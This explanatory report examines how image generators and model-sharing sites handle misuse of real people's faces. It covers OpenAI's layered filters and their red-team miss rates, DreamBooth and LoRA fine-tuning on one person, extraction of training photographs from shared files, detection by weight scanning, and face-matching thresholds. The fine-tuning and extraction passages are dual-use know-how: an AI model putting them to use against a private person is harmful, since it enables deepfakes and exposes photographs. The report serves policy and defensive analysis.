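OpenAI has used all four controls in different products. With its older DALL·E image generators, it tried to block all pictures of public figures. The GPT-4o image generator, launched in March 2025, was more permissive. Adults could upload and edit photographs of other adults, subject to limits on sexual, violent and hateful content, but nobody could edit photographs of children. The model could also draw public figures unless they opted out.

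OpenAI's head of model behaviour at the time explained the reasoning in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. The company did not want to decide who is "important enough" for special treatment, so it offered the opt-out to anyone its models could depict. This makes sense for famous people, whose names the company can add to a list. But the generator can depict the clerk as soon as someone uploads her picture, so her opt-out would have to include her face, and the company would have to compare every upload with it.

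Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI launched in September 2025, had much stricter rules. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI restricted image uploads showing photorealistic people, accepted no video uploads, and blocked the generation of real people except users who had consented through a feature called cameo. According to the news site iAfrica, cameo users scanned their own faces to make videos of themselves and could let others use the scan.

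OpenAI also tested its filters on sexual requests. The filters stopped 98.4% of the unsafe videos that used somebody's likeness and 96.0% of those that didn't. The prompts came from testers trying to break the rules, so the figures measure how well the filters block attempted abuse, not how often abuse occurs.

OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for access through the programming interface, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. OpenAI gave no reason when it announced the closure, so the closure does not show that users rejected the consent rule. It did end the most developed consent system among the products covered here, after about seven months in the app, and there is little public evidence of how well that system worked.

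The rules for still images remained permissive. ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and 2.5 (September 2026) rely on filters to keep users from misusing other people's faces. OpenAI acknowledges that both are realistic enough to make more convincing deepfakes without safeguards.

### The layers of checks in ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a series of checks around each request. They are easiest to understand by following the man's request for a picture of the clerk at her desk with the bottle.

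1. **The request.** A language model checks the text against OpenAI's policies before anything goes to the image generator. "Show her slumped at her desk beside an empty vodka bottle" names nobody and could come from someone illustrating a short story.
2. **The uploaded photograph.** A monitoring model checks the pictures that go into the generator. This one is an ordinary staff portrait.
3. **The two together.** The system analyses the photograph and the prompt in combination to detect malicious edits. Only here does it become clear that the user wants to put a real woman in a humiliating scene.
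4. **The finished picture.** The monitor examines the result before the user receives it. Without the original photograph for comparison, it would see a woman asleep at a desk, who might be invented.

So the combined check has to be the main safeguard for edits like this one. Fontana and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the Grok data and recommend safeguards that check the whole conversation, including the target's picture, any other pictures and the combined effect of several small edits. Even a perfect combined check can't determine whether the man has uploaded a colleague's photograph or the clerk has uploaded her own as a joke.

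OpenAI published a more detailed breakdown of its layers for Images 2.0. It wrote prompts to provoke policy violations, and the generator produced 685 violating pictures from 3,112 attempts. The prompt check caught 77% of these and the image check caught 87%. Together they caught 96%, leaving 27 pictures that would have reached users. If the two checks failed independently, about 20 would have got through, so the image check is more likely to miss a picture that the prompt check also missed.

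In thinking mode, the generator made far fewer violating pictures (464 in 6,944 attempts), because OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures. But the filters missed 12.5% of those. The share of all attempts that ended in an undetected violation was almost the same in both modes, a little over 0.8%.

The corresponding figure for Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models, is 1.09%. OpenAI doesn't publish a separate figure for pictures of real people. It includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "Other", along with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to trick the model and image-based requests. In that category, 1.64% of test prompts led Sunburst to produce an unsafe picture that the filters would have let through. The figure was 1.53% for Flare, the other 2.5 model, and 2.08% for Images 2.0. Neither 2.5 model's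 difference from Images 2.0 was statistically significant.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this result how well the filters protect the clerk. If real people make up a tenth of the category, the failure rate for them could be anywhere from zero to over 16%, depending on how many of the failures involve them. The test also used prompts designed to cause violations, so ordinary users will see such pictures much less often. Someone judging the safeguard should ask OpenAI for a separate result on compromising edits of uploaded photographs, and ask whether those photographs show private people.

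### The current rules at Google and xAI

Google also lets adults upload photographs of people to Gemini and edit them. Users under 18 can't edit images. Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* advertises that Nano Banana 2 can keep a person's look the same across several pictures, and suggests using it to make memes. Google tells users not to violate anyone's privacy, and its policy bans non-consensual intimate images, as the trade publication Search Engine Journal reports. The upload process doesn't require the consent of the person shown.

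The company behind Grok now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, bans undressing real people, depicting them in a sexual context and impersonating them deceptively. It also bans pictures that defame people or show them in a false light, which would cover the vodka picture. Like Google, SpaceXSI does not require users to get consent before they upload a photograph. The rules bind the user, and a filter may or may not enforce them.

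Both companies accept complaints from the people depicted, but their systems cover different things. A person can complain to Google about any image or video of her that someone made with the Gemini app without her explicit consent. She must be at least 18, have a personal Google account, pass a selfie and live check, and upload the file. Google may then block or restrict the account that generated it. The process does not remove the file from circulation, and Google gives no updates on its investigation. If Google's software classifies the file as not made by Google's AI, she can't submit the complaint.

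xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) offers removal within 48 hours, and the person reporting doesn't need an account. It covers only intimate or sexual material on Grok. There is reason to check such promises. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues, in which reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about such content worked quickly.

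If the man made the vodka picture with Gemini, the clerk could complain to Google and might get his account restricted, but the picture would stay in the department's chat. If he made it with Grok, the 48-hour process would not apply, because the picture isn't sexual. She would have to send an ordinary report that the picture shows her in a false light, and SpaceXSI's policy sets no deadline for those reports.

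## Handling models fine-tuned on one person

If Google or xAI restricts his account, the man in the clerk's department can still download a free image model, fine-tune it on photographs of her and run it on his own computer. No company sees his request, the photographs or the picture. Only the sites where people share such models, the services that train them and the people who publish photographs of the clerk can still help prevent this.

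### How fine-tuning ties a face to a word

DreamBooth, a widely used fine-tuning method, captions every photograph of the person with a phrase such as "a photo of sks person", where "sks" has almost no meaning to the model beforehand. Training then continues as usual, with the network estimating the noise in each photograph. Because "sks" appears only with that person's face, the network lowers its error by linking the two.

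With so few photographs, the model could soon draw her whenever a prompt asks for any person at all. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IDDM*, describe the usual remedy, a second term in the training loss:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\|^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon'-\epsilon_\theta(x'_{t'},c')\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. The first term covers photographs $x$ of her, with captions $c$ that contain the new word. The second covers pictures $x'$ of other people with an ordinary caption $c'$, and keeps the word "person" from coming to mean her in particular. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

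Most people train a small add-on file instead of the whole model. The usual method, *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, for each weight matrix $W$ and replaces $W$ with $W+BA$. If $W$ has 1,280 rows and 768 columns, it holds 983,040 weights, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 16 hold 32,768 between them, a thirtieth as many. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine et al., 2026) surveyed 63,288 shared files and found that rank 16 was the most common size.

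Fine-tuning a model on one person produces a file of a few megabytes, small enough to email. A company's filters run on its own servers, so they have no effect on someone who runs the file and the original model at home.

### How many such files people have shared

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) made the first large count of models meant to depict identifiable people. They studied Civitai, a site for sharing image models, which had about 3 million registered users by late 2024. They checked that uploaders used the tag "Celebrity" almost exclusively for models meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, then collected the details of every model with that tag. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. About 80% were LoRA files. The researchers did not generate pictures with any of the models.

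The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models in the Stable Diffusion and Flux families on Civitai and on Hugging Face, a more general site for sharing AI models, because tags depend on the uploader. This sample, which left out rarely downloaded models, contained 2,081 models of real people, 96% of them women.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) instead used Civitai's own "person of interest" flag and counted 33,804 add-on files in January 2025, 15% of all add-on files on the site. The two methods give similar counts. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that the total had reached at least 50,000 by the time Civitai removed its models of real people later that year. Users were uploading nearly 2,400 a month at the end of 2024, so new uploads alone would explain more than half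 of the difference.

### How many of them show private people

Nobody has counted the private people who have had models fine-tuned on them, and the methods used so far couldn't produce a count. Wagner and Cetinic cleaned up the models' file names and used three language models to identify each person. They kept an answer only if at least two language models agreed on the name and country. This gave 8,243 different people, mostly actors, adult performers and other public figures. Language models can't identify a private person such as a clerk, so a file of her would be labeled "unknown" and dropped. Subtracting 8,243 from the total number of files doesn't give the number of private people either, because one actress may have dozens of files.

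Hawkins and colleagues noticed that the "Celebrity" tag covered far more than celebrities. Uploaders had tagged 1,165 of the models with "Instagram" or "Insta", and one of the people shown had fewer than 10,000 followers.

Civitai let users post "bounties", paid requests that other users competed to fulfil. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323 were for a real person, 289 of them women. Most were people with a public profile, chiefly actresses. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* describes at least one bounty for a private person with no significant presence online.

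Private people are therefore probably a small share of the shared files, though even 1% of 50,000 would be 500 files. Most files of private people also won't be on public sites. A file of an actress attracts thousands of downloads, but only people who know the clerk would want a file of her, and the man who made it has good reason to keep it on his computer or share it in a private chat.

### What a file gives away about the photographs

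The file can also expose the photographs of her used to train it. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2024) presents FineXtract, a method for recovering them. Extraction from a base model means searching for a few memorised pictures among billions, whereas a fine-tuning set may contain only 20, and the attacker has the model from both before and after the fine-tuning.

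The method assumes that fine-tuning moves the model part of the way from the pictures it used to produce, with distribution $p_\theta$, towards the training photographs, with distribution $q$:

$$p_{\theta'}(x)\propto p_\theta(x)^{1-\lambda}\,q(x)^{\lambda}$$

In this formula $\lambda$ is the distance covered. It is 0 before fine-tuning, and at 1 the model would produce only pictures like the training photographs. Rewriting this in terms of noise estimates and solving for $q$ gives

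$$\epsilon_q=\epsilon_\theta+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,(\epsilon_{\theta'}-\epsilon_\theta).$$

The program amplifies the change that fine-tuning made to the noise estimate, much as generators amplify the effect of a prompt. If fine-tuning moved the estimate a third of the way to its target, tripling the change moves it all the way. The attacker doesn't know this fraction, $\lambda$, and has to find a suitable factor by trial and error.

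FineXtract then generates 50 images for every training picture, groups the ones that closely resemble each other, and keeps the most central image of each group. The researchers compared these with the real training pictures using a copy-detection score, counting 0.7 or more as a strict match and 0.6 or more as a loose one.

| Fine-tuned model | Pictures recovered, strict | Pictures recovered, loose |
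|---|---|---|
| Full model, paintings | 6% | 22% |
| Full model, objects | 25% | 45% |
| Full model, shared on Hugging Face | 13% | 38% |
| LoRA file, paintings | 1% | 5% |
| LoRA file, objects | 4% | 18% |
| LoRA file, shared on Hugging Face | 2% | 11% |

The paper's figure of about 20% of the pictures recovered in most cases is by the loose standard. The attack recovered much less from LoRA files, the kind that people mostly share. If those lower rates held for a LoRA file trained on 20 photographs of the clerk, an attacker would recover between one and four of them by the loose standard and probably none by the strict one. This estimate is uncertain because the main tests used paintings and objects, and recovery became harder as the number of training pictures grew.

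The attacker in these tests also knew the training caption. In a smaller test on four sets of paintings, loose recovery fell from 35% to 15% when the researchers had to reconstruct the caption from the weights, and to zero with no caption. But some files contain clues to the caption. Africa and colleagues found that 21% of the files they surveyed carried a detailed training record, including caption and trigger-word counts.

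Whoever trains a model can make the training photographs harder to recover by covering random squares of them. This cut recovery from 35% to 8%, but the squares mostly carried over into the generated pictures and made them useless.

If someone fine-tunes a model on their own private photographs and shares the file, a few of the photographs may be recoverable from it. But for the clerk, this leak could be useful as evidence. She can easily show that a file draws her face by generating a portrait with it. A recovered photograph could also show where the pictures came from, for example if it had appeared only in her department's chat.

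### Banning the files

On 22 May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, even if the content was innocent. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) includes private individuals in the ban, along with celebrities and influencers. It attributes the ban to new laws and the demands of payment companies that Civitai needed to keep.

Civitai's old rule banned sexual pictures of real people on the site, but as Hawkins and colleagues point out, it did not clearly ban a model that could make them if the model's sample pictures were not sexual. The new rule closes this gap, though it may not be fully enforced. Civitai had already banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued.

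The ban also did not remove copies that people had already downloaded. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before deletion, and users organised to save the files. 404 Media traced more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where they had generic names such as "Test model". The reporter identified them with a list of the deleted models and their hashes, the fingerprints that Civitai keeps for each file. Hugging Face could use the same list to block exact copies, but even a trivial change to a file gives it a new hash.

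Hugging Face's own requirements are less clear. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, which would cover nearly all these models. Some months later, 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. Either the wording had changed or the two read it differently. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed some of the models that reporters sent it and left others online. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that many such tools were still there in 2026. These cases involved models of famous women that journalists went looking for, whereas a model of the clerk under a generic name could stay up indefinitely.

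Even so, the ban gives private people some protection, because it ended the largest open market where someone could ask strangers to make a model of an acquaintance. It doesn't affect people who can train one themselves.

### Asking for consent

Civitai also said that it was working with partners on ways to verify consent, so that it could one day restore models of people who had agreed. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that hosts require evidence of consent before they accept a model of a person. A statement from the uploader is not evidence. In four of the bounties that Ghosh and colleagues studied, the requester said the pictures showed himself or his wife. In one, he said so only after other users questioned the request, and the site had no way to check.

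A service that trains models for customers can check whose face is being used more easily than a site that hosts the models, because it receives the photographs. It could ask for a live selfie and compare it with the faces in the training set, as some companies do for uploads to their own products. Dai and colleagues cite a study that counted more than 868,000 LoRA models trained in one month on RunPod, which rents out computing power. Not all of these were of people, and a company that only rents out machines may never look at what its customers do with them. But the number suggests that much fine-tuning happens on hardware the customer doesn't own, where a check is at least possible.

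### Scanning the files

Hosts still judge uploads mostly by what the uploader writes about them. Two recent methods examine the weights instead. Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to find files made for child abuse imagery without generating any. In the simplest case, a LoRA file changes a layer of the network by

$$\Delta W=\gamma\,w\,a^{\top},$$

so that an input $x$ shifts the layer's output by $\gamma\,(a\cdot x)\,w$. The vector $a$ determines which inputs set off the change, $w$ is what the change adds, and $\gamma$ is its strength. An uploader who picks a different trigger word alters $a$ but leaves $w$ roughly the same. The researchers therefore calculated the main direction of $w$ in each layer and trained a simple classifier on these directions.

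The researchers tested the method on 957 harmless files in seven categories, such as faces, birds and textures. The AUC was 0.976, where guessing gives 0.5. On the files trained on faces, it separated adults, youths and children with an AUC of 0.993. A host can therefore use the method to detect that a file was trained on someone's face and estimate roughly how old the person looks, but it was not designed to identify the person.

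*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to find the prompt that brings out what a file has learned. It first searches, without generating images, for prompts that the file's weights respond to strongly. It then generates images for the best few, with and without the file. A prompt that gives consistent images with the file, and clearly different ones without it, probably reveals what the uploader trained the file on.

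When the program finds a prompt that always produces the same woman, the host can recognise her if she is an actress. If she is the clerk, the host has nobody to compare her with and cannot tell whether she is a real private person, the uploader or an invented character. The host could require a live selfie from the uploader and compare it with the generated face. That would stop the man from sharing a model of the clerk, but it would also block people who have invented a character, since they cannot easily prove that the face belongs to no one.

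A complaint is much easier to handle than a routine scan. If the clerk sends her photograph and a link to the file, the host knows whom to look for and only has to compare a few generated portraits with her picture.

### Invisible changes to photographs

A person can also try to alter her photographs before posting them so that they are less useful for training. Several tools add a pattern, too faint for most viewers to notice, designed to make a model fine-tuned on the photographs learn her face badly. Dai and colleagues tested three of these tools on 50 people from a celebrity dataset, limiting the change in each pixel to 8% of its full range. They fine-tuned a model on each person's photographs and measured how closely the generated faces resembled the person.

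| Protection | Average similarity to the real person |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.38 |
| SimAC | 0.21 |
| Anti-Diffusion | 0.13 |

On a second celebrity dataset, the three tools scored 0.44, 0.24 and 0.22. The two stronger ones work well, at least against an attacker who uses the photographs unaltered. An attacker might first try to remove the pattern, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that cleaning up published photographs can weaken this kind of protection. Wagner and Cetinic describe an arms race in which new models and fine-tuning techniques keep overcoming old defences. *LoRA Patching* (2025) calls such defences fragile, but it tested them against older face-editing programs, not against fine-tuning on one person.

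The person who posts the photograph is at a lasting disadvantage because the pattern stays as it was on the day she posted it, while the man can wait for a better tool. Protection also has to cover nearly every picture of her, since with current generators a single unprotected photograph may be enough. The clerk didn't take the newsletter photograph and can't alter the copies that her colleagues already have. A social network could apply a pattern to every upload by default, which would help more people than leaving it to individuals. This would make abuse harder for casual abusers but wouldn't stop persistent ones.

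### Fine-tuning on oneself without being traceable

Some people want a model of their own face, for example to make profile pictures. They keep their photographs private but post the generated portraits, and anyone can run one through a face matcher to find out who is behind an anonymous account. Dai and colleagues designed IDDM for this situation. It makes the model's portraits harder to match to the person while keeping each one attractive and a reasonable likeness.

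The program splits her photographs into two groups and repeats three steps ten times.

1. **Fine-tune briefly** on the first group, which stays unaltered.
2. **Alter the second group** slightly, within the same 8% limit. Some of the adjustments keep the photographs suitable for training. The rest lower the similarity between the face that the model now draws and her real face, according to four face matchers.
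3. **Fine-tune** on the altered photographs, then start again with the updated model.

The second step concentrates on whichever matcher still recognises her best. If $s_m$ is the similarity that matcher $m$ reports, its weight is

$$w_m=\frac{e^{s_m/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.03.$$

If there were only two matchers and they returned 0.6 and 0.5, the first would get about 97% of the weight. Users can set $\rho$, the share of adjustments that go to picture quality, to choose between better portraits and more privacy.

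At the most private setting in the main comparison, average similarity on the first celebrity dataset fell from 0.69 to 0.43. Dai and colleagues also tested IDDM against seven face matchers, most of which weren't used in training, each set to a false match rate of one in 10,000. The matchers linked 94% of ordinary generated photographs to the right person, compared with 62% of those made with IDDM. For prompts requesting studio-style portraits, the figure fell from 69% to 23%. GIFT, an existing method that alters each finished picture, did almost as well, with 65% and 25%. The main advantage of IDDM is that its user doesn't have to treat every picture before posting it.

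A person who posts ten such photographs should therefore expect a face search to identify her from at least one. The tests measured only recognition by machines, and her friends may well recognise her too, since the portraits are meant to stay faithful. IDDM also does not protect the model file. It is designed on the assumption that she keeps the model private, and the model is trained partly on unaltered photographs, which someone with the file might try to recover.

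IDDM would not stop the man in the clerk's department, who wants his pictures to look like her and would not use it. An avatar service could make it the default for its customers, who mostly want to share pictures of themselves and may not realise that a face matcher can trace them from those pictures.

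## Setting a face-matching threshold

To check a live selfie against an upload, or a shared model file against the clerk's photograph, a company must decide how similar two faces have to be to count as the same person. No single threshold works for every check, because one that rarely errs when a matcher compares two photographs can falsely match almost everyone when it searches a large collection. The company must therefore first decide what it will compare a generated face with.

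### What a company can compare a face with

| Compare with | What a match suggests | Whom the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The user's reference photo | The output still shows the person in the upload | Anyone the model depicts without an upload |
| A register of people who enrolled | The output shows someone who asked for protection | Everyone who hasn't enrolled |
| The training set | The model may have copied a photograph or learned a face | People who appear only in users' uploads |
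| The web | The output resembles someone with photographs online | People with no photographs online |

For the vodka picture, the reference photo is the natural choice to compare against. One comparison is enough to confirm that the woman at the desk is still the woman in the newsletter, even after several edits, though not who she is or whether she agreed. A register would catch the picture only if the clerk had enrolled. If she had, it would also catch her face when the model had learned it in training. The training set is most useful for tests before release.

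Searching the web for matching faces would cover the most people. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) lists PimEyes, Lenso.ai and Eyematch.ai among the services that already search for faces. But a generator that sent every output to such a service would also send it the faces of its customers' friends and relatives.

### How false matches add up

Suppose a register holds $N$ people and the matcher has a false match rate of $f$. A generated face that shows none of them escapes a false match only if all $N$ comparisons come out right. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

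$$P = 1-(1-f)^N,$$

which is close to $Nf$ when $Nf$ is small. At a strict setting of one false match in a million comparisons, it grows as follows.

| People in the register | Chance of at least one false match | Expected false matches per face |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 8 billion | Practically 100% | 8,000 |

Grother gives the example of a casino that looks out for 500 known cheats. With 10,000 visitors a day and the same false match rate, it would wrongly flag about five visitors daily.

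Image generators have far more traffic. During the surge of early January 2026, Grok made about 490,000 images a day. If each showed one face, matching them against a register of 10,000 people would wrongly stop about 4,900 images a day. If another 50 images did show someone on the register and the matcher caught them all, about 99% of the flagged images would still be mistakes.

The formula assumes that comparisons fail independently and that $f$ is the same for everyone, and neither is quite true. Grother adds that some search algorithms keep their false alarm rate roughly constant as the register grows. The formula is good enough for planning, but the company should then measure the false alarm rate on its own register.

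### What a stricter threshold misses

A company can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, but the matcher then misses more pictures of the person. The increase is small on good photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports NIST results from 2026 for an algorithm that ranked 112th of more than 350 on border-control photographs. The algorithm missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million, and the higher-ranked algorithms missed fewer.

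Generated pictures are harder to match. In Dai and colleagues' tests of IDDM, matchers set to one false match in 10,000 missed 6% of ordinary generated photographs and 31% of studio-style portraits. In *Beyond Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) ran one matcher on published sets of synthetic faces, in which each invented person appears in many pictures. Tightening the false match rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000 raised the share of missed matches from 0.8% to 4.4% on Vec2Face, from 2.7% to 16.1% on IDiff-Face and from 18.3% to 35.5% on CemiFace. Some of these misses occurred because the generator had failed to keep the face the same across pictures.

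A rough calculation shows what much stricter settings would cost. On Vec2Face, two pictures of the same person had an average similarity of 0.458 with a standard deviation of 0.129, and two pictures of different people averaged 0.007 with a standard deviation of 0.072. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the threshold $T$ for a false match rate $f$ and the share $m$ of true matches missed are

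$$T=0.007+0.072\,z_f,\qquad m=\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-0.458}{0.129}\right).$$

Here a share $f$ of a bell curve lies more than $z_f$ standard deviations above the mean, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. At one in 1,000, the formula predicts a miss rate of 3.8%, fairly close to the measured 4.4%. The table applies the formula to a company that accepts false alarms on 1% of its pictures.

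| Compared with | False match rate needed | Threshold | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference photo | 1 in 100 | 0.17 | 1% |
| 10,000 people | 1 in a million | 0.35 | 20% |
| 1 million people | 1 in 100 million | 0.41 | 36% |
| 8 billion people | 1 in 800 billion | 0.51 | 66% |

A better matcher would miss fewer true matches. But real crowds contain relatives and lookalikes, who score higher than a bell curve predicts, so the lower rows probably understate the false match rate. Either way, checking an output against the upload should still be reliable and take little compute, while searching a register should become less reliable as more people join it.

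### The enrolment problem

To protect a private person through a register of faces, a company needs her photograph. She would have to hear about the register, trust the company with her face, and then enrol with every other company that runs a generative model. Most private people will never do this. Companies could share one register so that she had to enrol only once, but a breach would then expose everyone on it.

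To protect people who haven't enrolled, the company would need a database of everyone's faces, because it can't know in advance whose likeness somebody will misuse. That database could identify almost anyone in almost any photograph, which would threaten private people more than most of the pictures it would stop. It would also work badly, since each generated face would match thousands of strangers.

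Keeping only embeddings offers limited protection. Anyone who steals the clerk's embedding and uses the same matcher can search for her in other photographs. The thief may also be able to reconstruct her face, because Arc2Face, one of the generators that Borsukiewicz and colleagues survey, produces photorealistic faces directly from embeddings.

A register also affects people who aren't on it, because the company has to compute an embedding for every face in every output to find the few who enrolled. It should delete these embeddings straight after the check.

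The photographs in a register also go out of date. Grother reports a test in which a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI searched photographs of 1.6 million people. Ten years after enrolment, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men who had enrolled as young teenagers. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60, so a register that accepts minors would need to ask them for new photographs much more often than it asks adults.

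### Real faces in synthetic collections

Researchers have compared generated faces with training photographs most closely for synthetic face collections, which are made so that engineers can train face matchers without using pictures of real people. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) compared six of these collections with the real photographs used to train their generators. A face matcher scored every pair of a synthetic and a real picture, and the researchers examined the 1,500 highest-scoring pairs for each collection. In all six, they found synthetic faces that several observers unanimously took for a real person in the training data. For DCFace, such cases were easy to find among the top 100 pairs, although its makers had already removed faces that were too similar to training photographs.

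Three of the six generators were trained on CASIA-WebFace, a set of photographs from the film database IMDb, so their results concern public figures. The other three were trained on FFHQ, about 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Most people on Flickr are presumably private individuals, so the results from these generators are some of the more relevant evidence for the clerk.

The high scores alone prove little, because a generator that had copied nobody could produce the same result. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel set a threshold that wrongly matched one pair in 10,000 on a standard benchmark, and nearly every synthetic face exceeded it with some training photograph. At that rate, a face compared with 70,000 strangers should get about seven false matches, and by the formula above its chance of at least one is 99.9%.

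The researchers therefore judged by eye and discarded many high-scoring pairs. Some showed young children, who are hard to tell apart both by eye and with a matcher. In others, the synthetic picture contained no face, or the two pictures didn't look like the same person. The researchers did not run the same search against real photographs outside the generators' training data, which would have shown how often observers agree that a chance resemblance is a match.

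### Matches to people the generator never saw

*Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, the October 2026 study by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, did include such collections. Nearly every face matched someone in them, which the researchers call *phantom leakage*, and the arithmetic accounts for this. They used five face matchers, each with its threshold set for a 0.1% false match rate on a standard benchmark. At that rate, the formula predicts that 99.997% of faces will match somebody in a collection of 10,572 people, the size of CASIA-WebFace.

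The result also depended heavily on the matcher. One synthetic set, HyperFace, matched CelebA 0.3% of the time with one matcher and 97.4% with another, although both thresholds were meant to give a false match rate of one in 1,000. CelebA has about as many people as CASIA-WebFace, so 0.3% would imply an actual false match rate of about three in ten million. A threshold that a vendor calibrated on one kind of photograph can give a false match rate that is off by a factor of thousands on another kind.

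The researchers' own measure, *Scaled Overlap*, compares two distributions of scores.

1. For each real person's picture, find the most similar picture of a *different* real person, and average the score over the five matchers. These scores show how alike strangers in the collection naturally are.
2. For each synthetic face, find the most similar real picture in the same way.
3. Work out how far up the first list each synthetic score falls, and take the average.

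In symbols,

$$SO = 100\int_{-1}^{1} f_S(x)\,F_R(x)\,dx,$$

where $f_S$ is the distribution of the synthetic faces' scores and $F_R(x)$ is the share of real scores below $x$. Suppose four real people have nearest-stranger scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and two synthetic faces score 0.45 and 0.65. The first synthetic face beats half of the real scores and the second beats all of them, so Scaled Overlap is 75. A value of 50 means that synthetic faces are as close to real people as real strangers are to each other, and a higher value suggests that the generator has copied identities.

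The researchers calculated the measure for single pictures and for identities, where they averaged the embeddings of all pictures of each synthetic person. They covered nine synthetic sets and four real collections, three of which show mainly celebrities. Only three of the 36 combinations exceeded 50 at the identity level, and in all three the real collection had been used in making the synthetic set. The table compares some of these results with those from the older method.

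| Synthetic set | Real collection | Did the generator depend on it? | Faces with a match at 0.1% | Scaled Overlap, identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 100% | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 100% | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 100% | 57.1 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | No | 100% | 47.6 |
| HyperFace | CASIA-WebFace | No | 100% | 5.1 |
| HyperFace | CelebA | Yes | 8.8% | 0.0 |

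CemiFace is the set that contains copies of real photographs. Without these copies, its identity score was still 89, while its score for single pictures fell from 53.7 to 49. Each remaining picture was no closer to a real photograph than strangers are to each other, but averaging them identified a real person. A company that checks outputs one at a time could miss this kind of leak.

The researchers checked the measure by mixing real photographs into HyperFace in known proportions, and the score rose linearly with the share of real ones. But the score is an average over the whole set, so it will hardly change if one portrait in 100,000 is a copy of the clerk's. The researchers recommend checking the highest-scoring pairs by eye to find individual cases. The calculation also requires the training data, which most commercial developers don't disclose.

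### Setting the threshold from people the model never saw

*FaceKit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a generator trained on photographs of patients with 50 rare diseases, most of them children. These are private people with strong reasons not to appear in a model's output. Published face-matching thresholds come mostly from tests on adults, and the researchers' matchers were worse at telling these children apart, so they set the threshold using the patients' own photographs.

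1. **Hold some patients back.** They trained a generator on 3,602 photographs of 2,547 patients and kept 957 photographs of 661 other patients out of the training.
2. **Measure chance resemblance.** For each held-out photograph, they found the most similar training photograph of a patient with the same disease.
3. **Set the threshold.** They chose the similarity that only 1% of the held-out photographs exceeded, and repeated this for 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%.
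4. **Test the generator.** They made 4,785 synthetic faces and counted how many exceeded the same threshold.

The generator can't have copied a child it never saw, so any match between a held-out photograph and a training photograph comes from coincidence or the matcher's errors. The held-out children have the same syndrome as the training children and appear in the same kind of photograph, which raises similarity scores. If synthetic faces match training photographs more often than held-out ones do, the excess must come from the generator. A general threshold would count the resemblance between children with the same syndrome as copying.

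| Held-out photographs flagged | Synthetic faces flagged, ArcFace | Synthetic faces flagged, AdaFace | Synthetic faces flagged, LVFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 5% | 2.78% | 3.39% | 3.01% |
| 20% | 12.73% | 16.01% | 15.40% |

None of the three matchers flagged more synthetic faces than held-out ones at any setting. A different measure, which responds to lighting and texture, flagged more synthetic faces at most settings, for example 8.6% against a reference of 5%. But that measure barely distinguished pairs of photographs of the same patient from pairs of different patients, so it probably picked up the look of clinic photography.

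This is good evidence that the generator didn't copy patients wholesale, with two reservations. First, Chen and colleagues found that the matchers could distinguish synthetic faces, as a group, from real ones. If a generated copy of a child scores lower than a second real photograph of that child would, a threshold set using real photographs could miss the copy. Second, 0.17% of the faces is about eight pictures. A hospital should have someone look at those before it shares such a generator, because even one recognisable child would matter.

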